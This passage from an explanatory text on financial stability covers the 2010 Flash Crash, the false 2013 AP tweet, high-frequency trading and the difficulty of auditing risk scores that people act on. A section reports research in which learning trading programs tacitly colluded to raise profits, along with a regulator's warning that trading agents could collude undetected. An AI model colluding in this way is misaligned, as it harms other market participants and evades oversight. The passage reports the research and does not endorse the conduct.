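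Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The most important contract that afternoon was the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500 index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
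| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts. The E-mini falls about 3%. Arbitrage traders buy it and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7%. |
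| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are below 1% of their morning level. The Chicago exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop. |

The fund's program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both human traders and programs that took price into account.

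The 9% rule created a feedback loop because the program's own sales added to the volume it was following. If each contract it sold changed hands m times in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09m contracts in response, a loop gain of 0.09m. The effect is slight when m is 1. When m is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the program sells about two thirds faster than when m is 1. When m is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and each round of selling triggers a larger one. These values of m are invented, but the official account confirms that high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth and that the program sold faster as volume rose.

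The pace of the fund's selling cannot explain the fall by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 faster, at about 7,000 a minute, in the five or six minutes after the pause, but by then buyers had returned and the price was rising.

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved beyond set limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left. An order to sell at any price could then match a "stub quote", an offer to trade at an absurd price that a market maker posts only to meet a duty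 to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

Such trades were a small part of the total. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Exchanges later cancelled the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 level.

### What the high-frequency traders did

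*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses exchange records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. Of the 15,422 accounts active on the day of the crash, it classes 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as slower market makers. Both groups bought and sold heavily but kept their holdings small.

During the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders traded in the direction of very short price movements, while market makers traded against those movements. In a second when the price rose by one tick, its smallest step, the 16 high-frequency accounts together bought about 32 more contracts than in a second when the price did not change. They tended to sell again 10 to 20 seconds later. The market makers sold about 14 more contracts when the price rose.

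Kirilenko and colleagues report in the version published in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed, so a sudden change in their behaviour is unlikely to have started the crash. In an earlier version, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that the traders' normal behaviour still made the crash worse. These traders often took the last hundred or so contracts available at the best price just before the price moved. This costs slower traders a little in a calm market, but when buyers are scarce it uses up the few remaining offers to buy and pushes the price down sooner.

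The firms' small holdings also limited how much of the selling they could absorb. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while investors building positions bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders seldom held more than 4,000 contracts, and market makers seldom held more than about half that, so together they could take roughly a fifth of the 30,000-contract gap. Traders with other strategies, such as arbitrage, bought most of the rest as the price fell.

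### The disagreement over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staffs blamed the fund's large order, which was executed without regard to price in an already thin market. Kirilenko and colleagues agree, but this is not independent confirmation, because the official report drew on an early version of their analysis. The order's size was not enough on its own, since the E-mini market had absorbed two one-day selling programs at least as large during the previous year.

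In 2015 the American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, and accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one doesn't intend to trade on to mislead others. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but that did not settle whether his orders had caused the crash.

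Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, think it highly unlikely that spoofing caused the crash. They rebuilt the order book millisecond by millisecond and found an unusual surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, consistent with the spoofing accusation. But those orders were far from the current price, and on the days they tested, surpluses that far from the price had little or no relationship with later price changes. They acknowledge they cannot rule out that some programs searched these distant orders for signals.

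They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled its highest daily message traffic up to then. The two afternoons were similarly tense, but prices did not collapse on the second, so heavy automated traffic alone does not cause a crash.

Two other explanations concern the connections between markets. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage broke down before the crash. Arbitrage traders normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Without them, the fund could reach only E-mini buyers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at the worst moment sellers offered E-minis more than 1% below what buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund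 that tracks the same index. He and Menkveld estimate the cost to the seller at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order. In *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) found that the division of trading among many venues helps explain the extreme price moves.

The last explanation is that trade data arrived late. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a "late" label, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The five-second pause came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the label or the pause helped. The regulators did not regard delayed data as the main cause, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary.

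The fund's order is the best-supported trigger. It explains when the fall began better than how deep it went, which depended on how many other traders stopped buying.

### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by about 143 points, or 1%, within roughly three minutes. The S&P 500 lost about 0.9%, which briefly removed some $136 billion from the value of its companies. By about 1:13 p.m., after the news agency and the White House denied the story, prices had returned to their earlier levels.

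Many firms already used programs that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion", and the fall began too soon for most people to have checked the report. This evidence is circumstantial, because a person can also read a dozen words and press a button within seconds, and other programs may have sold only because the price was falling.

False news caused sharp falls in share prices before computers began reading the news. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex cut the company's share price by about 60% in 15 minutes. In 2013, however, a single false message about an attack on the White House moved the whole American market in three minutes. The market recovered just as fast, because anyone in Washington could see that the White House was intact. A false report about a bank's losses would be much harder to disprove in six minutes, and depositors might withdraw their money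 before it was disproved.

### When automated traders steady prices

These episodes are rare, and on ordinary days automated trading seems to make markets work better. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange introduced software that updated its quotes automatically, starting with some shares and adding others over several months. This allowed Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld to compare shares with and without the software at the same time. Automated trading increased in the shares that had the software, and for large companies the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed.

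In 2018, Jonathan Brogaard and five co-authors examined whether the benefit persists in a crisis. Using Nasdaq trading data from 2008 and 2009, they studied the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. On average, high-frequency traders bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying, which slowed the move. The researchers found little sign that high-frequency traders caused such moves.

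When several shares moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders no longer supported the market. They took more offers than they supplied, which added to the pressure on prices.

Risk limits are a likely reason why a trading firm that can absorb selling in dozens of unrelated shares has to stop much sooner when the whole market falls. Suppose a firm holds positions of £1 million, each of which typically gains or loses £10,000 in a short period, and it limits the typical change in their total value to £100,000 or less. If the positions move independently, their gains and losses partly cancel and the firm can hold 100 of them. If they all move together, it can hold only ten.

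The study also uses "extreme" in a mild sense. A New York trading day contains 2,340 ten-second periods, so a share has two or three such moves on an average day. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary jolts but much weaker evidence about a day like 6 May 2010. Support can also disappear in a single market when few people are trading. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then regained much of the loss.

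### Traders that learn to collude

The programs in these studies mostly followed rules that people had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied programs that work out their own strategy using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the mutual fund experiment. Each program had some information about an asset's true value and traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits.

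In a simplified example, an asset is worth £110 but trades at £100. Two informed traders buy it, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by £1. Both pay the final price.

| Behaviour | Units bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3.33 | £106.67 | £11.11 |
| Hold back | 2.5 | £105 | £12.50 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 2.5 and 3.75 | £106.25 | £9.38 and £14.06 |

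A trader who stops cooperating gains £1.56 once. If the other trader then competes in every later round, the first trader loses £1.39 each time and is worse off overall after two rounds. Programs can learn to retaliate this way from the price alone. They trade lightly until the price moves more than expected, then trade aggressively for a while.

This works only if the price shows who stopped cooperating. When random trading is heavy, a program cannot tell a rival's purchase from noise. Dou and colleagues found that the programs could still end up with high profits, because unlucky losses put them off aggressive trades, as in the hot stove effect, and they all became too cautious.

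Either way, prices contain less information. In the example, competing traders close two thirds of the £10 gap between price and value, while colluding traders close only half. Liquidity can also fall, so an ordinary order moves the price further. After a shock, a wrong price might therefore last longer. The programs' caution could also slow a justified fall.

The result comes from simulations in which programs practise for very many rounds in a market whose rules never change. Real traders face new rivals and conditions before they have learned that much. The nearest evidence from outside a laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that in areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not after only one did. This makes learned collusion plausible in finance but does not show that it has happened there.

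### Would AI make crises faster?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because AI systems process information better, draw on common data and act faster. Their model is a version of the global game used earlier for bank runs, in which investors choose whether to run or stay.

For speed, they assume that a share μ of investors are AI systems whose withdrawals always succeed, while a human's attempt succeeds only with probability p. If everybody tries to leave, the share that gets out is

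M = (1 − μ)p + μ.

The financial system fails if more investors get out than its strength, θ, allows. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of calm is at least c/b. An investor at the tipping point considers every share of leavers from zero to M equally likely. At strength θ* the chance of calm is therefore θ*/M, and setting this equal to c/b gives

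θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.8 and p is 0.5. With only human investors, the system fails if its strength is below 0.4. If half the investors are AI systems, the failure point rises to 0.6, and a system that could survive the departure of half its investors goes from safe to unsafe.

The formula only partly supports the argument built on it. It cannot show that a crisis would unfold faster, because everyone in the model decides once, at the same moment. AI raises the failure point only because more withdrawals succeed. A good banking app would do the same for humans, and if p reached 1, adding AI would change nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were already close to p = 1 in 2023.

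The other two reasons partly conflict. In this model, better private information does not change the failure point, but it makes runs more complete when they occur and reduces needless withdrawals from sound institutions. It also makes depositors rely less on public signals, so a single outcome becomes more likely under the condition for bank runs given earlier. Common data make depositors rely more on public signals, which makes a single outcome less likely. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the effect of common data to be strong because AI systems share training data, methods and suppliers, but the model assumes this.

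The records from 2010 show programs trading and withdrawing within seconds, and the experiments with language models show that shared information can make the models sell together. The claim that this behavior can lead to a coordinated run is theoretical. Such a run requires AI systems to leave early because they expect others to leave, but the language models in the mutual fund experiment never ran from a strong fund.

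Danielsson and Uthemann also predict that AI will make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse. The study by Brogaard and co-authors fits this pattern, but it covered simpler programs that mostly traded one share or a few related assets. Danielsson and Uthemann think an AI system that works across many markets might hedge better and keep buying when those programs stop, but it might also learn to exploit other programs' weaknesses. No crisis has yet shown which is more likely.

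### The Bank of England's changing assessment

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has discussed these risks since before firms used AI agents widely. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) asked whether AI models could harm financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand, could amplify outside shocks or collude in ways that evade detection. He added that heads of trading would be held responsible.

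On 15 October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall named herding and closer links between important sectors, such as gilt trading, as possible future risks. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running scenarios and simulations.

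FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* later reported that Breeden considered it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. This is especially difficult in trading, because a program that waits for a person's approval loses the speed for which the firm bought it.

Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The first two dangers were already in the 2024 speech, so the warning does not mean that the Bank had since observed them.

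It is also consistent with his evidence of October 2025, which concerned the use of AI at that time. The Financial Policy Committee still judged in November 2026 that AI agents had only a limited role in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter. The Committee also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked exactly as its owner intended.

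## Why a score in use is hard to check, and how to measure its effect

If regulators respond to a warning and no crisis follows, the outcome alone does not show whether the warning was wrong or the response worked. The same problem arises in checking an automated risk score whenever somebody has acted on its warning.

### Counting the warnings that came true

Suppose a model issues warnings about 100 banks, 40 of which would fail if nobody reacted. Supervisors order all 100 to raise capital. This saves 30 of the 40, so 10 fail. An auditor who counts the failures concludes that 10% of the warnings were right, although 40% were.

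Retraining can turn this mistake into real failures. A model retrained on these records gives similar banks a 10% chance of failure. If supervisors act only on scores of 20% or more, they leave the next 100 such banks alone, and 40 fail. If they instead order every such bank to raise capital whatever its score, the model keeps predicting 10%, which matches the results. The model is then performatively stable, but 10% is the risk for a bank that has raised capital. A new supervisor who takes it for the risk of doing nothing may decide that the orders are unnecessary.

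A self-fulfilling score leads the auditor to the opposite mistake. Suppose only ten of the 100 banks would have failed without a warning, but depositors see the scores and run, causing 30 more to fail.

| | Supervisors act on the warnings | Depositors run after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that would have failed without a warning | 40 | 10 |
| Effect of the reaction | 30 fewer failures | 30 more failures |
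| Banks that fail | 10 | 40 |
| Warnings that the auditor counts as right | 10% | 40% |

A model whose warnings cause failures is rated more accurate than one whose warnings prevent them. The two effects can also cancel out. If 25 banks would have failed without a warning, and the reaction to it saves 15 of those but brings down 15 others, the auditor still counts 25 failures and sees no sign of the reaction.

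An auditor cannot solve the problem by comparing banks that got a warning with banks that did not. Suppose 100 banks get a warning, 40 of them would fail without help, and 2% of the banks without a warning fail. If supervisors save 30 of the 40, 10% of the warned banks fail. If they save 39, only 1% fail, and the model appears to pick out the safest banks. The auditor also cannot rely on the warnings that supervisors ignored. Supervisors usually leave a warned bank alone because they have some other reason to think it sound, so these banks would fail less often than other warned banks even if nobody had acted on any warning.

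### Why more past data does not help

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, separates two quantities that ordinary tests treat as one. Historical risk is a model's average error when it forecasts events without affecting them. Deployment risk is its average error when people act on its forecasts. Schmitt proves that past data cannot reveal deployment risk if nobody acted on the forecasts when the data were recorded. The proof uses a very simple model,

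Y = μ(H) + βA + ε,

where Y is the outcome, H is everything known beforehand, A is the action that a forecast leads to, and ε is noise. If A was always zero in the past, the term βA was zero too, so the records are the same whatever β is.

Before the invented lender from earlier used a score, 4% of its customers defaulted. Once it publishes a score of 4%, the default rate rises to 6% if the feedback coefficient is 0.5, stays at 4% if the coefficient is zero, and falls to 2% if it is −0.5. The old records fit all three cases equally well, so collecting more of them would not help distinguish the cases. Records from when the score was in use do not help either if the lender always charged the same interest rate for the same score.

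Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Schmitt's second theorem, traders act on a forecast, and their trades reduce the price movement it predicted. Suppose a signal correctly points to a price rise of 1%. One model forecasts 1%, and a cautious model forecasts only 0.25%. The strength of the reaction is how many percentage points trading takes off the rise for each point forecast.

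| Strength of the reaction | Rise after the full forecast | Error | Rise after the cautious forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.85% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.75% | 0.5 |

A test on past data corresponds to the top row, where the full forecast is perfect. Above a strength of 0.6, the cautious model is more accurate, but only because it causes less trading. A model that allowed for the reaction would be more accurate than both. At a strength of 1, for example, a forecast of 0.5% would be exactly right.

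Schmitt also proves that the gap between the two kinds of risk is small if the actions are small or barely affect the outcome, so past data can still be useful. Historical tests are reliable for a complicated model that trades £10,000 a day in a large market, but not for a simple rule that controls a tenth of the market.

### When using a signal destroys it

In Schmitt's examples, the forecast is a fixed function of the data. When an official instead uses a market price or a survey of forecasters, the traders or forecasters can anticipate how the official will use it, and this changes the price or the survey answers.

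Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found this problem in proposals for central banks to set policy using private forecasts of inflation. Suppose a bank aims for 2% inflation and raises interest rates only if private forecasts exceed 2%. A shock then occurs that would push inflation to 4% if the bank did nothing. If forecasters expect the bank to deal with it, they forecast 2%, so the bank does nothing and inflation reaches 4%. If they forecast 4%, the bank acts and inflation stays at 2%. Either way, the forecast is wrong. They show that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which forecasters understand the policy. They conclude that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy, though private forecasts may still contain useful information.

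Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume forecasters share one true model. Nobody knows the true model, so Woolsey would combine the central bank's forecast with private ones. This weakens the case for ignoring private forecasts, but the bank would still have to work out how much of its expected response those forecasts already include.

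Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, asked how much an official can learn from a share price in this situation. A simplified example shows their main result. A supervisor wants to help a bank if its shares would otherwise be worth less than 50p, and help adds 10p to their value. Investors know the bank's condition and expect the supervisor to act correctly. If the price is 55p, the shares may be worth 55p without help, or they may be worth 45p without help and investors have added the 10p they expect from a rescue. The supervisor should help only in the second case, but the price is the same in both.

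The supervisor can tell the two cases apart if its examination of the bank is accurate enough. If the examiners' estimate is never wrong by more than 4p, an estimate of 47p rules out 55p, so the bank must need help. If the estimate can be wrong by 6p, an estimate of 50p fits both cases. In general, the largest possible error must be less than half of what help adds, which here means less than 5p. If it is just below that limit, Bond and colleagues find that there may be other equilibria in which the supervisor steps in too often. If it is above the limit, no share price is consistent with what investors expect the supervisor to do, and Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading.

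Market prices therefore cannot replace bank examinations, even though investors in the model know more than the supervisor. The problem disappears if intervention harms shareholders, for instance because the supervisor sells the bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors. Expected intervention then lowers an already low price, so each possible condition of the bank has a different price.

The result also affects research on whether officials use market prices. Investors' expectations of a rescue raise the prices of the banks that are about to be rescued. Researchers who compare prices with later interventions may therefore find only a weak relationship and wrongly conclude that supervisors ignore the market. Bond and colleagues suggest adding a security that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. In the example, a high price for that security would show that the 55p reflected an expected rescue.

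Officials' use of prices can also discourage the research that makes prices informative. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may trade less on what they know if the government learns from prices. A speculator who discovers that a bank is weak can bet against its shares, but if the falling price brings a rescue, the shares recover and the bet loses money.

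### Debt that converts at a share price

Some proposals would remove the supervisor and let the share price trigger the action. Contingent capital is bank debt that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble, which reduces the bank's debts when it would struggle to raise new money. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) examines contracts that convert as soon as the share price falls to a set level.

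In their example, a bank has one share and owes 90 to ordinary bondholders and 10 in contingent debt. The contingent debt converts into shares if the share price is 5 or less. The results depend on how many new shares its holders receive.

| New shares | Value of the bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 106 − 90 − 10 = 6 | (106 − 90) / 4 = 4 | Both prices are consistent |
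| 1 | 104 | 104 − 90 − 10 = 4 | (104 − 90) / 2 = 7 | Neither price is consistent |

If conversion creates three new shares, investors who expect no conversion pay 6, which is above the trigger of 5, and investors who expect conversion pay 4, which is below it, so either expectation confirms itself. If conversion creates one new share, no price is stable, because a price of 4 triggers conversion, which would make the share worth 7, and a price of 7 prevents conversion. The same two patterns appeared earlier with jumps in a published forecast. Two new shares would avoid both, because at the trigger price of 5 they are worth exactly the 10 that the bank owes.

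Sundaresan and Wang generalised this into a theorem that a share price is unique only if conversion never transfers value between the two groups. The theorem would have ruled out contracts that punish shareholders for letting the bank take excessive risks. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the theorem, which had appeared in the journal version in 2015. In their model, asset values move continuously and at random, and a unique price can exist even when conversion penalises shareholders. Static models, such as the example with three new shares, can still have several possible prices. The correction does not establish a unique price for the contract with one new share, because conversion there benefits shareholders.

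There is no market evidence on these theories, because banks have used other triggers. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) reports that every such bond issued until then was set to convert based on accounting figures. Two laboratory experiments at Virginia Commonwealth University offer some evidence. In the earlier one, with 424 students, groups of ten traded an asset worth between $2 and $8. If the median price fell below $5, a conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others.

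*Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers* (Prescott and Price, 2012) reports that the trigger often made the wrong decision. It was wrong 38% of the time for assets worth $3 to $5 when conversion raised the asset's value, and 33% of the time for assets worth $5 to $7 when conversion lowered it. In other sessions, students acting as regulators saw the price and decided for themselves whether to convert. Close to the $5 line, they were wrong about half the time in some versions. When conversion was impossible, prices had stayed close to the asset's true value, so the feedback probably caused the errors.

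In the later experiment, some regulators had a 50% chance of seeing the asset's true value. The traders knew this but tended to trade as if the regulators always saw it, which caused many errors when the regulators did not. Better information for the regulator solves the problem in the theory of Bond and colleagues, but it helped less in the experiment when traders misjudged how much the regulator knew. Both experiments used students and small stakes. The price was a good guide when the asset's value was far from $5, which is when a supervisor needs the least help.

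### Gaming a known formula

People can also change a signal on purpose. In Sundaresan and Wang's example with assets of 106, conversion gives the holders of the contingent debt 12 in shares instead of 10, and leaves the original shareholder with 4 instead of 6. The debt holders can try to force conversion by selling borrowed shares to push the price down to 5, then return the borrowed shares using the new ones they receive. The original shareholder gains by buying shares to keep the price up.

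Sundaresan and Wang cite a real fight of this kind from 1994 and 1995, over options that paid out if the price of certain Venezuelan government bonds rose to a set level. The fund that owned the options bought the bonds to push up the price, and the investment bank that had sold the options tried to hold it down. At the height of the fight, about 20% of the bonds changed hands and the price rose by 10%. That rise came from the fight over the options and was not a sign that Venezuela's finances had improved.

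Companies can game accounting figures too. Lehman Brothers used Repo 105 transactions to move assets and debts off its books for a few days around each reporting date. Consumers can do something similar by paying off a credit card just before the bank reports the balance and borrowing again afterwards. If they instead pay off the debt for good, their score improves because they really are safer.

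A common kind of audit checks only the firms that a score flags as risky, and it misses gaming completely. Suppose a lender flags firms with high debts. Of 1,000 firms, 100 have high debts and 10% of those default, while 2% of the other 900 do. Half of the indebted firms then learn to hide their debts. Of the 50 firms still flagged, 10% default, as before. But these firms now account for only five of the 28 defaults, down from ten. To notice the change, an auditor also has to check the firms that were not flagged.

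### Withholding scores at random

The most direct way to measure a score's effect is to withhold it in randomly chosen cases. In the example of the 100 warnings, the model's owner could send 50 at random and withhold the other 50. On average, five banks in the first group would fail and 20 in the second. Because chance alone decided each bank's group, the difference of 30 percentage points estimates the effect of the warnings. The 40% failure rate in the second group also shows how good the forecasts were.

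This test would let about 15 banks fail that supervisors could have saved, so nobody would run it. Withholding the score is much easier to defend for small loans. The lender described earlier never discovered that its score was too harsh on 500 rejected applicants, who had a predicted default rate of 12% and a true rate of 5%. If it lent to 200 of them, chosen at random, it would see about ten defaults instead of the 24 it expected, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Detecting small effects requires far bigger trials. To detect reliably that a score raises defaults from 7.5% to 8%, a lender would need about 45,000 borrowers in each group.

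Randomly delaying scores is less disruptive than withholding them. If supervisors receive a random half of the warnings a month late, comparing the late warnings with the on-time ones measures the effect of receiving a warning a month earlier. This comparison doesn't measure the full effect of the warnings, because supervisors eventually receive all of them.

Random trials can still mislead when people move money between the groups. Suppose a regulator publishes bad scores for half of a country's weak banks, and depositors move £1 billion from each of them to one of the other weak banks. The two groups now differ by £2 billion a bank, although each bank with a published score lost only £1 billion. If the regulator published all the scores, depositors might move much less money, because fewer banks would look safe. Depositors can also treat a missing score as a signal if they guess why it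 is missing.

Schmitt proves that random variation in actions makes it possible to estimate deployment risk. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. The proof assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the action, which is often untrue. A trade's effect on the price typically grows with the square root of its size, so a trade 100 times as large moves the price only about ten times as far. Multiplying the effect measured in a small trial by 100 would therefore overstate the larger trade's effect about tenfold. With risk limits, as in the earlier example of forced selling, scaling up a small trial would instead understate the effect.

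### Comparing cases just above and below a threshold

A rule with a cut-off may provide a similar comparison where nobody can withhold scores. Suppose a lender offers easier terms to every borrower whose predicted risk of default reaches 5%. Borrowers at 4.9% and 5.1% are almost equally risky, but only the second group gets the easier terms. If 5% of borrowers just below the cut-off default, compared with 3% just above it, the easier terms probably prevented about two defaults per 100 borrowers.

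This estimate holds only near the line, so it does not show what easier terms would do for a borrower with a predicted risk of 20%. It also fails if borrowers can adjust their scores to land on the side they prefer, because the two groups then differ in more than their terms. An unusually large number of borrowers just on the favourable side of the line is a warning sign of such adjustment.

A dispute about American mortgages shows another weakness. Benjamin Keys and co-authors reported in 2010 that borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, despite their better scores. They concluded that lenders had checked borrowers above 620 less carefully because those loans were easier to sell to investors. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued in 2014 that lenders used 620 as their own screening cutoff, whether or not the loans were easier to sell. The jump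 in defaults was real, but loan sales and screening both changed at 620, and the comparison alone could not separate their effects.

### Releasing a score in stages

A third comparison, between regions that already have the score and regions still waiting, is possible when a provider introduces it in one region at a time. Suppose defaults rise from 4% to 7% in the early regions and from 4% to 5% in the waiting ones. The one-point rise in the waiting regions probably reflects the economy, so the additional two points in the early regions would be the effect of the score. The New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic quotes for some shares before others in 2003, which allowed the same kind of comparison between shares.

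The calculation assumes that without the score, defaults would have risen equally everywhere. That would be false if the provider started with the regions it was most worried about. People may also react before the score arrives, and lenders that operate in regions with and without the score may change their behaviour in both. Once every region has the score, no comparison group remains, so a slow effect can go unnoticed. Introducing the score to regions in random order removes the first problem but not the others.

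### Sealed forecasts

Sealing a forecast prevents people from reacting to it and lets forecasters prove later what they predicted. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) tested whether they could recognise a bubble before it ended and forecast roughly when it would end. They wrote three forecasts and on 2 November 2009 published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters calculated from its contents. Nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint, but changing even one letter of the document would change the fingerprint. They added a fourth forecast in December and published all four documents on 3 May 2010.

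The method also makes it harder to hide failures. A forecaster could seal many contradictory forecasts and later open only the successful ones, so Sornette and colleagues committed to reporting every case. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (Sornette and Johansen, 2001) shows why this matters. Sornette and Johansen searched Hong Kong share prices from 1980 to 1999 for their warning pattern and counted nine alarms, at least five of which preceded a large fall. At least one large fall came without an alarm. Given six large falls in 120 two-month periods, they calculated that the probability of getting five correct alarms by chance was about four in a million.

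Sornette and Johansen identified the nine alarms after the event, when they could see which falls had happened, but that calculation treats the alarms as if somebody had issued them at the time. The two also had to judge borderline cases, such as a fall of about 15%. Even slight adjustments to fit known results can make a pattern look far more reliable than it is. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* itself accepts that only forecasts made in advance avoid this problem.

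The sealed forecasts did much worse, though there were only four. They covered Brazilian shares, an American corporate bond index, gold and cotton, and only the bond index and cotton turned out to be bubbles, according to Slashdot's *Econophysicists Develop and Test "Bubble Index"*. The cotton result was unclear. A phys.org article, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reports that cotton's price fell 12% in 30 days within the forecast period, but that the bubble still seemed to be growing by the researchers' indicators. They could call this a partial success or a failure, which is a reason to define success before sealing a forecast. The next round covered seven bubbles, with likely end dates for four of them, and a later volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) covered 27.

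Sealing a forecast measures its accuracy when nobody reacts to it, but not the effect of publishing it. A forecaster could measure both by tossing a coin to decide whether to publish or seal each forecast. In the example of the 100 warnings, about 40% of the sealed ones and 10% of the published ones would come true. Sealing a forecast also doesn't stop others from reaching it with the same method and acting on it. Anyone who had read Sornette's papers could have run a similar analysis on cotton prices and traded on the result.

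### Measuring herding across a market

All these methods compare some firms or borrowers with others. They are poorly suited to a model that the whole market uses, because no unaffected firms or borrowers are left for comparison. Researchers then have to study how investors behave as a group.

The most common measure of herding comes from a 1992 paper by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. For each share and each quarter, it is

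H = |b − p| − AF,

where b is the proportion of buyers among the funds that traded the share, and p is the average proportion of buyers across all shares in that quarter. AF is the average size of |b − p| that chance would produce if funds traded independently. If p is 50% and 70 of 100 funds buy a share, the difference is 20 points. Chance accounts for about four, so H is 16 points. If only ten funds trade it and seven buy, chance accounts for about 12 points and H is roughly eight. Lakonishok and co-authors found an average H of only 2.7 points among 769 American pension funds.

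The measure has a serious weakness for studying crises, because subtracting p removes whatever funds do to all shares at once. If 90% of funds sell every share in the same quarter, b and p are both 10% and H is slightly below zero, so the rush to sell does not count as herding. The measure also ignores the size of trades and any shares that funds buy and resell within the quarter. Most importantly, it does not show why funds traded alike. To study a risk score, a researcher would have to test whether H rises when the score changes, and whether it rises more among funds that use the score than among others.

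### Simulated markets and system-wide exercises

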